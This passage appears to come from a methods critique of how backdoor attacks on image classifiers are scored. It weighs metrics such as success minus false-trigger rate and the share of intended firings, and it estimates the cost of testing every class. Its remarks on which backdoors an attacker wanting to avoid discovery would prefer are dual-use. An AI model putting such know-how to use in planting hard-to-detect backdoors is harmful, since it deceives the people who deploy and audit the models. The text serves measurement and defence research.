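One candidate is the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate, which is 95% − 10% = 85 points in the ten-class example. This has the same form as Youden's *J*, a standard score for diagnostic tests that subtracts the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses *J* to score methods that sort models into clean and backdoored ones, but the same calculation works equally well for a trigger meant to separate administrators from everyone else.

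When the score is the attack success rate minus the misfire rate, a perfect source-restricted backdoor scores 100 points. A perfect all-to-one backdoor scores 0, as does a broken model that gives every input the target label. But this score weights success and misfires equally. A backdoor with 85% success and no misfires scores the same 85 points as one with 100% success and 15% misfires, although an attacker who fears discovery would much prefer the first.

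Another candidate is the share of firings outside the target class that the attacker intended. In the example the trigger fires on 1,750 such photographs, 950 of which show the administrator, so the share is 54%. This resembles precision, and it depends on who wears the glasses. If the administrator accounts for a share *s* of the wearers other than the chief executive, then:

intended share = (*s* × success rate) ÷ (*s* × success rate + (1 − *s*) × false trigger rate)

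| Administrator's share of wearers | Intended share of firings |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 9, as in the test set | 54% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% |

The model is the same in every row, so a figure from a test set with equal numbers of photographs per person probably won't apply anywhere else. The formula is still useful to anyone who knows how often each person will wear the glasses, and the two rates it requires are in the tables.

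Neither number shows that the false triggers are concentrated on the lookalike. If the trigger fired on 100 of each colleague's 1,000 photographs, instead of 450 of the lookalike's and 50 of each other colleague's, the total would still be 800, so the difference would still be 85 points and the intended share 54%. A paper that reports only a few numbers would do better to give the success rate, the average false trigger rate and the false trigger rate for the worst class, each with the number of images it was measured on.

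Evidence from a related problem also favours separate measurements. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues ranked attacks by how many traces they leave in the images, in the network's internal features and in its parameters, with a separate ranking for each and a combined ranking. They then removed attacks with low success rates and measured how closely the new rankings agreed with the originals, where 1 means identical. With a cut-off of 60% success, agreement was 0.94 to 0.96 for the separate rankings and 0.73 for the combined one. With a cut-off of 80%, it was 0.76 to 0.91 for the separate rankings and 0.56 for the combined one.

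### What it would cost

Researchers could object to repeating experiments because they already have too many to run. The experiments in *SoK* took more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half each. Doing each run ten times would have taken more than four and a half years of computing time.

That objection applies to repeated training, but not to testing every class, which requires no extra training of the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10, filling all four tables takes 40,000 predictions. Training for 100 epochs processes 50,000 images 100 times, or 5 million images, so the predictions add less than 1% to the computation.

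The clean model needs its own training run, but many researchers already have a clean model. Yang and colleagues trained ten for each dataset, and both *Diversity Matters* and Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues report the accuracy of models without a backdoor. Anyone with a clean model only needs to run it on the triggered images as well. Researchers who can't repeat every experiment could repeat the one or two that support their main claim and publish the rest, labelled as single runs.

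Physical triggers are harder to test because somebody has to photograph each person wearing the glasses, whereas software can add a patch to 10,000 pictures in seconds. If the recogniser covers a thousand people, photographing all of them may be impractical. A tester could instead photograph a random sample of non-source people, plus the few whom a clean model most often confuses with the source or the target. The two groups need separate counts, because the random sample is for estimating the average false trigger rate, while the lookalikes are for finding a bad case.
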